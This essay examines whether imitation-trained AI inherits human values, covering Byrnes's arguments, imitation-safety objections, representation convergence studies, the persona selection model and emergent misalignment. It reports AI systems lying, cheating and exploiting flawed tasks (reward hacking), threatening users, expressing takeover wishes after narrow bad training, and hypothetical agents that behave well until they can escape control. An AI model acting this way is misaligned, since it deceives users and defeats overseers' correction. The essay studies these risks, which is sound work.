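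Protein models are an intermediate case. In a forum debate, one participant pointed out that a model trained only on protein sequences learns about biological structure that nobody taught it. The other replied that evolution had already found those structures, and that random strings of the same letters would have taught the model nothing about biology. A predictor can therefore learn solutions from a process that involves no people, but it does not learn human values from them.

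In 2023, tailcalled expected imitation to reach roughly the level of the best humans in every field, and perhaps a little beyond, but not to produce truly new abilities. Language models have since contributed new results in mathematics. Their developers also trained them with reinforcement learning, so those results do not show what imitation alone could have done.

### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes uses tailcalled's question to explain why today's language models seem kind and why he expects later AI to be ruthless. His argument has roughly these steps:

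1. An AI that accomplishes something difficult did not pick its outputs at random, so something must explain them.
2. For a current language model, the explanation is almost always that a person would write the same thing in similar circumstances.
3. People who act kindly in text usually stay kind when circumstances change, so a model that copies them mostly copies lasting kindness.
4. An AI that gets its abilities from rewards does not inherit this. Watching a man queue for ice cream teaches it how to get ice cream, but gives it no wish to queue or to treat the man well.
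5. Such an AI will be kind only while kindness pays, unless its designers find a reward that makes it care about people. Byrnes is working on this problem and considers it unsolved.

The third step requires human text. The fourth describes how a predictor of sensor data could give a planner knowledge of how people behave but no concern for them.

Byrnes supports the second step by guessing how likely a model would be, after each stage of training, to write a correct proof of a difficult theorem. The table shows these guesses and adds the gain from each stage in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the probability.

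| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Gain in bits | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting parameters | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – | – |
| Prediction training | 0.1% | 156.1 | 95% |
| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 | 2% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 30% | 4.9 | 3% |

Byrnes attributes 99% of a model's skilled behaviour to imitation, but his figures give 95%. The exact share means little, because it depends on the starting probability, which is set mainly by the length of the proof. A random network almost never produces even a sentence, so many of the 156 bits account for spelling and grammar. If the proof were twice as long and started from 10⁻¹⁰⁰, prediction's share would rise to about 97.5% even if reinforcement learning contributed the same amount.

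The later stages of training also matter more in practice than their share suggests. A model that succeeds 30% of the time is useful in a way that one succeeding 0.1% of the time is not. Byrnes accepts this but argues that later training mostly selects among patterns the model has already learned from people.

He also admits that "what a person would write" is only an approximate description. The training data includes fiction and data dumps, and a model may respond to unfamiliar inputs in ways no person would. Imitating people also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, and Byrnes, who believes it had received no reinforcement learning, says its misbehaviour had a very human flavour. Whether a model imitates people is a separate question from which people and characters it imitates.

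### The case that imitation is safe

The most detailed defence of imitation is Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They ask whether an advanced system trained to imitate humans would take control of humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. They argue that no person has ever gained such control, and that very few people would accept extinction if they did gain it. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from one.

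This argument depends on the data coming from people. If the same system learned from the recorded behaviour of computer viruses, it would spread if it imitated them well. The argument also covers only extinction. People commit fraud and start wars, so a system that imitates them faithfully might do so too.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six objections, two from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the others from Paul Christiano, David Krueger, Gwern Branwen, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The table shows which replies would still work for a predictor of star brightness.

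| Objection | Reply | Does the reply need human data? |
|---|---|---|
| The part of a predictor that decides what to compute might seize resources to improve its forecasts. | Its choices have only ever affected the calculation, so it has no reason to model them as affecting the world. | No |
| Agents in one of the predictor's hypotheses might feed it false outputs. | A hypothesis that leaves out the agents and draws the data directly is simpler. | No |
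| "Do this optimally" may be easier to learn than "do this as a person would". | Nobody has ever acted optimally in the sense of taking over the world, so the two are easy to tell apart. | Yes |
| A model that is continuing a story about a superintelligence might carry out the plot. | A human author does not know how to take over the world and could not write a plan that works. | Yes |
| A model that simulates people planning must be able to plan, and might plan to take control. | Human planning is limited, and working out a plan inside the model does not carry it out. | Partly |
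| A hidden agent might predict well in training and pursue its own goal after release. | It has no need to believe in a world that lasts beyond the next update, and training would wear away a part that only approves correct predictions. | No |

The replies that depend on human data all assume that human ability or ambition is limited. They are unnecessary for a model trained on telescope readings of stars, because the objections they answer arise only when there are people or stories to copy. The other replies concern what happens inside a predictor, so they apply whether it is trained on text or telescope readings.

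The reply about a hidden agent may be stronger for a star model, because light curves contain no facts about training or release. Cohen and Hutter would answer that knowing such facts is different from believing that one's own outputs affect the world. They admit that the rest of this reply depends partly on the network's design.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the basic argument because nobody has ever suddenly gained the power to rule everyone else, so there are no records of what a person would do with it. The commenter thought some people would certainly use it to subjugate the rest. Another replied that there would probably be many imitators, none of which would become all-powerful overnight, and that very few people would want extinction. The first commenter also thought imitation was probably safe, but mainly because it was unlikely to give an AI such power.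 This reassurance is weaker because it depends on how capable the system becomes.

### How much imitation survives reinforcement learning

Cohen and Hutter contrast pure imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider a serious risk. Deployed language models lie between the two, because developers start from an imitator and then train it on rewards. To stop the model from drifting too far from the original imitator, developers often add a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ.

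*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that this penalty becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when the base model is only a prediction of what a trusted person would do. For example, suppose the trusted person would never take a certain harmful step, but the base model is uncertain and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A new model that always takes the step has a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, at that point, and a large enough reward could outweigh the penalty. If the base model had correctly given the step a probability of zero, the penalty would have been infinite.

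Byrnes illustrates the effect of rewards with a rough diagram in which, after prediction training, 50% of a model's behaviour is kind and stays kind, 1% is kind only until betrayal is to the model's advantage, and 49% is rude or incoherent. Rewarding kind responses can remove the 49%, but the people giving the rewards cannot tell lasting kindness from temporary kindness, so the ratio stays at 50 to 1. Rewarding success by any means can instead favour behaviour that is kind only while kindness helps. Byrnes expects the share of lasting kindness to shrink as this training continues, but he cannot calculate how fast. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he cites reports from heavy users that the reasoning models of 2025, which developers had trained this way, lied and cheated much more than the previous generation. This suggests that training on human text does not guarantee human-like restraint.

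The amount of reinforcement learning in training is also uncertain. In 2016, the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared machine learning to a cake, with prediction as the bulk and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* says this comparison fits modern language models, but adds that for agents, reinforcement learning may use more than a small share of the computing power. Byrnes first recalled hearing that reinforcement learning took over half of training compute, then changed the figure to 20% after a commenter offered a lower guess. Neither figure comes from a developer's published accounts, and Byrnes allows that the true share could exceed half.

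Compute is a poor measure of how much a model learns. A 10,000-token document supplies a correct answer at every token, whereas a pass-or-fail grade on a response of the same length supplies at most one bit. Byrnes used this comparison in 2026 to suggest that reinforcement learning might use half the compute but provide only about 0.01% of the information.

Several commenters objected to drawing conclusions from this figure. One noted that when a response passes, training raises the probability of every token in it, so the parameters can change much more than one bit suggests. Another argued that the amount of information a model learns doesn't show how much it matters. Learning which pastry a bakery is famous for takes information but doesn't affect safety, whereas a change in a model's goals might take very little information and matter a great deal. Byrnes agreed about the pastry but replied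 that prediction training also supplies goal-like behaviour, as in the example of the coat.

Experiments have not settled the matter either. Byrnes cites a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, in which models without reinforcement learning on checkable answers could usually solve the same problems as models with it, given enough attempts. Liu and colleagues reported the opposite the same year, finding that the trained model could solve some tasks that the base model never solved. Byrnes is not convinced that this shows new abilities. If a task takes 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each right 10% of the time, it will succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will succeed about 36% of the time without having learned any new kind of step. He cautions that these studies used open models that are now out of date.

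Levoso, a commenter on one of Byrnes's posts, argued that the growing share of reinforcement learning should make Byrnes less sure that abilities come mostly from prediction. Levoso also suggested, more optimistically, that an agent built on human imitation might pursue results but keep human-like goals. Another commenter was unsure whether mixing imitation with reinforcement learning would produce a ruthless agent with a few leftover human habits, or a basically human character with ruthless instincts that it would reject on reflection.

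The label "reinforcement learning" may also exaggerate the change in method. *RL in Name Only?* argues that common setups for training language models this way simplify the problem so much that they do not really need reinforcement learning methods. But Byrnes is concerned with which responses developers select. If they keep responses that succeeded by any means, they can reinforce cheating even with a method that closely resembles imitation.

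Developers can respond by rewarding models more carefully. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* pointed out that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 often exploited flaws in its tasks, and that Claude 4 did so much less after Anthropic worked on the problem. Byrnes replied that developers can correct cheating they can see. He worries about an AI that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control, because developers could not correct even one failure of that kind.

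Byrnes thinks that what an AI learned from people would be diluted most if the AI kept learning. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years and asking them to invent new sciences, as humanity did. He thinks they would have to choose which new ideas to keep based on what works, and that this new learning would gradually outweigh what they had learned from people. A commenter thought it more than 50% likely that regular training in good character would prevent this. Byrnes replied that such training works because, in human text, honest words usually follow a promise to be honest, so it should work less well as the models move away from that text. He also doubts that language models could keep learning in this way at all.

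A model can also learn by imitating another model instead of people. If one company trains a model with rewards and another trains its own model to predict the first model's reasoning, the second model learns entirely by imitation, but it imitates a model that was selected for results. Byrnes counts this as reinforcement learning, not imitation. Anyone relying on the premise that a model imitates people therefore has to check who or what produced its training data.

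### Two questions to ask

We can test the claim that a particular system imitates people by checking whether the data it predicts is itself behaviour, and whether anyone or anything will carry out its output.

| System | Is the predicted stream behaviour? | Will the output be executed? |
|---|---|---|
| Text model in a chat | Yes, people's writing | Yes, because displaying the reply completes the act |
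| Text model connected to tools | Yes, people's writing, including commands | Yes, by software |
| Star-brightness model | No | No |
| Ship-track model on a port's screen | Partly, the results of steering | No, though people may act on it |
| Ship-track model connected to an autopilot | Partly, the results of steering | Yes, by the autopilot |
| V-JEPA 2 with its planner | No, it predicts what follows a given action | No, the robot executes the action that the planner picks |

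If the training data record behaviour and the model's output is executed, the system may act as people do, to the extent that people produced the record and later training has preserved what the model learned from it. If the data don't record behaviour, the model has learned no conduct from them, and any safety in the system's actions must come from whatever chooses those actions. If the data record behaviour but nobody executes the output, the model only describes what people would do. That can change without any retraining, as when a shipping company starts using a forecast of its crews' routes to steer its ships directly.

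## Checking the claim that the model shares human concepts

A model can write like a kind person, or forecast a ship's route, without its internal activity resembling human thought. Optimists hope for some resemblance, because people could then direct an AI using concepts it already has.

The claim that a model shares human concepts can mean three things, and each needs different evidence:

- The model represents physical things as people do. To check this, a researcher can look for some part of the model's internal activity that tracks trees or storms.
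- The model represents human values. Here the researcher needs activity that tracks what people would approve of, even in cases where the usual signs of approval are misleading.
- Human values move the model, in the sense that they affect what it does. The evidence has to come from the model's choices, because a fraudster can know exactly what the victims want.

Human text makes the first two more likely, since people often write about objects and about what they want. This would make the claim a content premise. But some researchers argue that good predictors of the same world will arrive at the same concepts whatever data they learn from. If so, a model could share human concepts without any human text.

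### Why good predictors might arrive at the same concepts

Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, starts with a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they did, so in a sense it would contain their values. But nobody could point to the part that represents those values. The same is true of trees in a molecular simulation of a forest.

In real neural networks, researchers often find a single unit or a simple combination of units that responds to trees. Wentworth explains this by saying that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises whatever about a thing is relevant far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a tree makes no predictable difference across a field, because random air movements wipe out its effects. A network that cannot track every molecule therefore does better by storing the summary.

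Wentworth gave a 70% chance that networks trained for predictive power would represent human values in a similarly simple way. He then imagined training such a network further on rough data about what people want. The network might adopt its existing representation of human values as its target, or it might learn to predict how people collected the data, much as a reporter in the SmartVault example might simulate its human judges. For the network to adopt human values, the data would have to be good enough to point to them but too noisy to reveal how people collected it. He gave this a 10–20% chance if the network already represented human values in that simple way. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%.

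The 70% figure is for representing human values, and the 10–20% figure is for being motivated by them. Even the first figure depends on the system having people to predict. Wentworth argues that any model with enough *general* predictive power must contain human values, because people are part of the world it predicts. A model that predicts only the brightness of stars doesn't have that general power.

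A broader version of the argument comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They give three reasons:

- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.
- Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation.
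- Networks tend to favour simple solutions, which leaves fewer to choose from.

If this is right, the claim would hold even with different data or a different objective, so it would depend on neither.

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. They consider networks that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together. In the best solution, the similarity between the representations of *a* and *b* equals, up to a constant,

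log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

Suppose dark clouds and rain each make up 20% of observations, and 10% of pairs of nearby observations are clouds followed by rain. The similarity is ln (0.10 / (0.20 × 0.20)), or about 0.92. If every event has its own unique picture and its own unique caption, these probabilities are the same for pictures and captions, so a network trained on either will arrive at 0.92.

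The argument requires a one-to-one match between events and observations. Telescope observations don't meet this requirement, because a star looks equally bright whether two people on Earth have made a promise or broken one. Huh and colleagues accept that models with access to different information cannot fully converge, and give the example of trying to convey a belief in free speech through an image.

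### How to measure similarity between two models

Researchers compare two networks by checking which inputs each one represents similarly. They can't compare the networks unit by unit, because the same information may be stored in different places in each.

One measure, mutual nearest neighbours, compares which items two models represent as similar. Suppose one model processes 1,024 pictures and another processes their captions. For each picture, a researcher lists the ten other pictures that the first model represents most similarly to it, then lists the ten pictures whose captions the second model represents most similarly to its caption. The picture's score is the fraction of the ten that appear on both lists, so two shared pictures give a score of 0.2. The final score is the average over all the pictures.

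The highest score between language and vision models in Huh and colleagues' main comparison was about 0.16, so the models' lists of ten nearest neighbours shared about 1.6 items on average. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 items, because the score expected by chance is 10/1,023. The agreement is far above chance, but more than eight of the ten neighbours differ on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this gap is noise or a real difference. Their stronger evidence is that better language models agreed more with vision models.

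Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities between inputs rather than just the nearest ones. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two problems with using such scores to compare models of different sizes. The CKA score that unrelated models get by chance rises with the number of values in each representation. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high best score by chance.

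Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the items, so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and repeating the calculation many times. They counted a real score only if it exceeded what shuffling usually produces. After this correction, the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. The models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those items were. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, likewise conclude that whether models appear to converge depends on the measure.

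A high score also doesn't show that two models have learned the same thing. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random parameters had a CKA score of 0.864, compared with 0.612 after training. The untrained models had learned nothing, so their similarity must have come from their shared design and inputs.

Even a perfect score would not show what the shared representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If two models respond the same way to real diamonds and to good fakes, they agree completely, but the concept they share may be "diamond or good fake".

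### Accurate orbits without Newton's laws

Planetary orbits make a good test because people already know the concepts that explain them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences, each describing the planets of one solar system. The network learned to predict the next position, with each coordinate sorted into one of 7,000 bins. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

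The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. A network that had already learned Newton's mechanics should need few examples, because the force follows from the masses and the distance. But when they gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor.

The researchers also trained the model on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for formulas that matched its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. Three of the formulas did not depend on distance. The same search recovered the correct law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

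An experiment by Vafa and colleagues with the board game Othello suggests what such networks may learn instead. They took a network trained to predict moves and trained it further to reconstruct the whole board. The board it produced was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had apparently kept what it needed to predict the next move and treated boards with the same legal moves as the same.

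Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network's design was partly to blame. The network initially treated neighbouring bins as unrelated and never learned an accurate map of space, which it would need to calculate distances. They replaced the bins with exact coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up.

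They also varied how many past positions the network could see. If a planet's last two positions along one axis were 1.00 and 1.10, constant speed would take it to 1.20. If it reaches 1.19, the missing 0.01 comes from the sun's pull. A network that sees only two positions therefore has to work out the force. One that sees 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

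The researchers tested for both concepts with linear probes, which can use only a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. The table shows the share of variation that the best probes explained, where 1 is perfect.

| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network that saw 100 positions made better long-range predictions, even though it represented force less precisely. So two good predictors of the same orbits can rely on different concepts, and the more accurate one need not have the concept that scientists consider deeper. But people would recognise both concepts, so this result doesn't show that either network uses concepts foreign to humans.

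It also doesn't refute the hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which is about large models that perform many tasks. They accept that a system built for one narrow task might use shortcuts and not converge. Many sensor models are built for one narrow task, so this exception removes much of the reason to expect human concepts in them.

### Concepts in models of weather, galaxies and molecules

*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) looks for familiar concepts in GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned from about 40 years of weather records to predict the weather six hours ahead. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks GraphCast's internal activity into features. The autoencoder has 4,096 features, of which at most 32 can be active at any one location.

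One feature tracked tropical cyclones around the world. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cyclone locations it detected with the share of its detections that were correct, was 0.48. For example, a feature active at 100 locations would get this score if cyclones also covered 100 locations and 48 locations were in both sets. The best single unit of GraphCast scored 0.01, so the concept was spread over many units.

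The researchers then changed the feature's strength while GraphCast forecast Hurricane Ida. Strengthening it produced a more intense hurricane, and weakening it produced a milder one. The largest increase made the storm grow unrealistically, but smaller changes left its path roughly the same and kept wind and pressure in a physically plausible balance. The experiment is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the feature affects the forecast.

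MacMillan and Ouellette also found features that followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast neither receives as an input nor predicts. They suggest that the model inferred the ice from its effects on the weather, though they established only a correlation. As a control, they repeated the analysis on a GraphCast with random parameters. Some of that model's features also followed daily and seasonal cycles, so a seasonal pattern alone does not show that a model has learned a concept.

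A later study, *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on the idea that GraphCast has a single cyclone concept. It examined 205 cyclones using five separately trained sparse autoencoders. The best feature's typical F1 score ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, depending on the autoencoder. Information about a storm's position, strength and pressure was spread over several features, only some of which reflected both position and pressure. This general pattern recurred in all five autoencoders, but the individual features did not. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) says it is still unclear whether weather models learn reusable physical concepts or scattered correlations.

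Galaxies allow a direct test of convergence, because different instruments observe the same objects. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven families of models, including V-JEPA 2, on galaxy images and spectra (measurements of light at each wavelength). With data from 45,000 galaxies, it used linear probes to estimate each galaxy's mass, redshift and rate of star formation relative to its mass. Larger models generally did better. Models that represented these properties well also more often placed the same galaxies close together in their representations, but the similarity between representations as measured by CKA showed no reliable trend.

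To check that the physical properties contributed to this agreement, Borrell and colleagues removed the parts of the representations that their probes had used. Similarity fell in all 21 pairs of models they tested this way, whereas removing random parts did not reduce it.

Most of these models were trained on everyday images, and some also on text. Only one of the image models had trained mainly on galaxies, and it did no better than the general trend. The study shows that concepts learned from ordinary pictures can transfer to astronomy. It provides little evidence about whether a model trained only on astronomy would acquire concepts from ordinary life, as optimism about star models requires.

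Models of matter also converge, within limits. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. The better a model predicted the energy of a material, the more its representation resembled that of the best model. Models given a protein as a sequence of letters also had representations substantially similar to those of models given its three-dimensional structure, which suggests that the sequence models had learned something about how proteins fold.

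When Edamadaka and colleagues gave the models structures very unlike their training data, nearly all produced similar representations that contained little information. They were similar because the models had all missed the same details. Many of the models were also trained on calculated energies and forces rather than by self-supervised prediction, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the prediction objective.

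These studies are all biased because researchers mostly test for concepts that people have already named. For example, a researcher can find the feature that best matches existing storm records, but thousands of other features may match nothing in a textbook. The results show that models trained without text can represent some things roughly as people do, but not that most of what these models represent is familiar to people.

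### Concepts that make no difference to the data

None of this evidence concerns values. GraphCast can represent a hurricane in detail without representing it as a disaster, because the wind hardly depends on whether people have left their homes. A protein folds the same way whether people use it as a medicine or a poison, and a galaxy's mass doesn't depend on anyone's consent. Two models could match perfectly on weather, proteins and galaxies without either having a concept of harm.

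The natural abstraction argument leads to the same conclusion. A concept is worth storing if it summarises information that affects what the model observes elsewhere, and human values don't affect a star's brightness. Scaling up the model would not help, because even a perfect predictor of the star's brightness would have no use for a concept of human values.

An optimist can reply that much sensor data records human activity. The sea-ice result suggests that a model can infer something it never observes directly if that thing affects what the model does observe. People's wishes affect where they go, what they buy and whom they avoid. Video of daily life shows people offering things, accepting them, refusing them and pulling away. A model trained on it might predict better if it could tell willing participants from unwilling ones.

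This reply is plausible, but a simpler concept may predict just as well. Suppose a tanker leaves its route because hijackers take control. A model of ship movements would predict better if it detected the diversion. But a tanker might also divert because its owner ordered a new destination, and if the two kinds of diversion look alike from then on, distinguishing them would not improve the model's predictions. The model could merge them under "diverted ship", just as the Othello network merged boards with the same legal moves. That concept would leave out whether the crew consented, even though human decisions shaped every point in the data.

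Human concepts are also harder to use in models trained on sensory data. In one forum discussion, a participant imagined a predictor trained on everything people see, hear and feel, and expected it to learn human ethics in the process. Another replied that to ask it about a situation, people would have to forge the sensory data that the situation would produce if it were real. The more complete the model's sensory data, the harder this would be. With a language model, a user can describe the situation in words.

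### Testing for a particular concept

Whether a model "shares human concepts" is too broad a question to test. A reader can make it narrower in three steps:

1. Name the concept that the safety argument needs.
2. Ask whether having that concept would lower the prediction loss on this data.
3. If it would, probe the trained model for it.

The second step requires that earlier readings contain some trace of the concept and that this trace help predict later readings. Suppose half the ships in an area are heading for port and half are passing through, and each ship's earlier turn shows which it is doing. Ships heading for port slow down in the next ten minutes with a probability of 0.9, and the others with a probability of 0.1. A model that ignores the destination can do no better than predict 0.5, which gives an expected loss of 0.693 nats. A model that infers the destination has an expected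 loss of 0.325 nats. Now suppose some captains have lied about their cargo but steer exactly like the others. Knowing who lied would not lower the loss, so training does not push the model to represent who lied.

The table applies this step to several concepts, along with the substitute that a probe would need to rule out.

| Concept | Data | Would it lower the loss? | Likely substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
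| Tropical cyclone | Weather records | Yes | Any area of strong rotating wind |
| Destination | Ship tracks | Yes | Current heading |
| Hijacking | Ship tracks | Only if hijacked ships move differently | Any sudden diversion |
| Consent | Star brightness | No | None |

For the third step, the test cases should distinguish the concept from its substitute. The researcher should test a hijacking probe on many innocent diversions and report more than its overall accuracy. If only 5% of diversions are hijackings, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 95% of the time. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of its success comes from the network's design or the raw data. Changing the representation, as MacMillan and Ouellette did with the hurricane, shows whether the model uses it.

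A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a concept may be spread over many features or stored in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. But a successful probe is also suspect if representing the concept would not lower the loss. For example, if all the known liars in the test data sailed in the same month, a probe that seems to detect lies about cargo from ship tracks may only be detecting the month.

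Passing these tests shows that a model represents a concept, but not that the concept influences what the model does. A model that predicts ships' movements might represent danger to swimmers because crews slow down near beaches. An autopilot using its forecasts would slow down for swimmers only if their safety counted in how it chose routes.

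## Checking the claim that the data supplies good characters and norms

The fifth claim is that human text supplies good characters and standards of good conduct, and that developers can turn one of those characters into an assistant. A model can represent a concept without acting on it, but a character has wants and habits that guide what the model writes. For example, a model writing a kind character's next line will usually write something kind. The same text also contains swindlers, tyrants and stories in which an AI takes over the world.

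### One character out of many

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic set out the claim in detail in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). In their example story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. By predicting many such passages, it learns to simulate personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems.

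Post-training then selects and refines one persona, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. On this account, a user talks to something like a character in a story, and the network is more like the story's author. The account depends on both the prediction objective and the data, because a model learns to write characters' lines only if it is trained to predict text that contains characters. The data alone determines which characters it can write.

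Some behaviour of deployed assistants is hard to explain unless it came from human-written data. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about hiding its secret goal, it completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a common goal in stories of AI takeover. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded a wish for paperclips, so the goal probably came from those stories.

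Other behaviour, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, resembles no human character. Marks and colleagues compare the model to a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water and so writes a scientist who gets it wrong. The comparison is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to refute, because defenders can attribute any inhuman behaviour to the model's lack of skill.

The account is easier to test by looking at how models generalise. It predicts that training on a response will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, stating for instance that the United States had 38 states. In another, researchers trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers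 in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a language model to put security holes in code that users had asked for. The model then sometimes expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world when asked about unrelated subjects. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when bad training in one narrow area produces a broadly bad character. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes later versions of the experiment that used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

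*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control from the original experiment. When the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. In that context, the code no longer suggested that its author was malicious.

For example, suppose 1% of authors are malicious, 19% are careless and 80% are competent and well-meaning. A malicious author has a 50% chance of adding a needless security hole to a piece of code, a careless author 5%, and a competent, well-meaning author 0.1%. After one such hole, the chance that the author is malicious rises from 1% to 33%, and after a second hole from the same author it rises to 84%. If a teacher had asked for the holes and all three kinds of author were equally likely to comply, the chance would stay at 1%.

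Real training follows this arithmetic only loosely. Under the arithmetic, a few examples would make it almost certain that the author is malicious, yet models trained on thousands of such examples still behave well much of the time. Marks and colleagues also think the strict version of this view, in which further training only updates the model's beliefs about who is writing, is stronger than the evidence supports.

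One commenter objected that the account could also have explained the opposite result. Most people who write insecure code are badly trained, not evil, so the account would also have seemed to fit a model that stayed friendly. The reply was that the security holes in the training examples looked deliberate, and that the relevant question is whether malice becomes more common than before. The calculation supports the reply, because one hole makes malice 33 times as likely as before, even though the author is still more likely to be careless than malicious. The commenter's broader point still holds, because people should use an account of this kind to make predictions before they know the results.

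### Evidence from inside the network

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also looks for the bad character in the network's internal activity, and identifies a small set of directions that existed before the narrow training began. Removing them throughout the training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no bad training produced misalignment of up to 45.4%.

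Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced such features back to their likely source. In four open models, training on bad examples strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Artificially strengthening single features made well-behaved models misaligned up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the best matches to these features and repeatedly found stories of villains, domination and harmful agents.

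Similar evidence exists about the good character. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in the internal activity of post-trained models that tracks how much the model is acting as an assistant. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Post-training therefore appears to build on a character type that the network learned from text. Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may recognise features learned from text more easily than features created by post-training, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

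Selecting a bad persona may not be the whole explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the narrow training also damages the model's ability to simulate characters. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Soligo and colleagues argue that the model learns to be bad in general because that solution is easier for training to find than being bad in only one area. That explanation doesn't mention characters, though the general solution may be easy to find because the model has already learned about villains from human-written text.

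Developers can reduce emergent misalignment with inoculation prompting, which works like the security course. They change the training prompts to ask for the bad behaviour, so that producing it implies nothing bad about the Assistant. However, *Knowingly Wrong* reports that Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation prompting and later harmless training hid the misalignment from general tests, but it returned when a prompt resembled the original training examples.

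### Whether the character is all there is

If the Assistant's character explains everything an AI assistant does, developers only have to make sure that the character is good. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether it does. They describe a range of views about where the system's agency lies, by which they roughly mean its preferences about the future and its ability to act on them:

- On the "operating system" view, the network only runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it.
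- On the "router" view, post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses between characters, and this mechanism can serve a goal that none of them has.
- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while that serves them.

Their example of a router shows why a good character may not be enough. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could learn to route questions about the Olympics to Bob. Bob wouldn't know the answers, so the system would deceive its users even though no character was lying.

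A coin-flip experiment provides some evidence. The researchers wrote a user's message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 two tasks, one it likes and one it strongly dislikes, such as planning to poison a city's water. A coin flip would decide between them, but the message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. In one version, it wrote the result that led to the task it liked 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The base model usually gave each result about half the probability.

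The base model's even split is consistent with a predictor that has no preference about the outcome. The post-trained model showed a preference while writing the user's part of the text, where it was not supposed to be speaking as the Assistant. The network itself might have acquired the preference, or the Assistant's traits might have spread to everything the network writes. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, but it shows that a post-trained model is no longer a neutral predictor of text.

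### Changing the stories and keeping the objective

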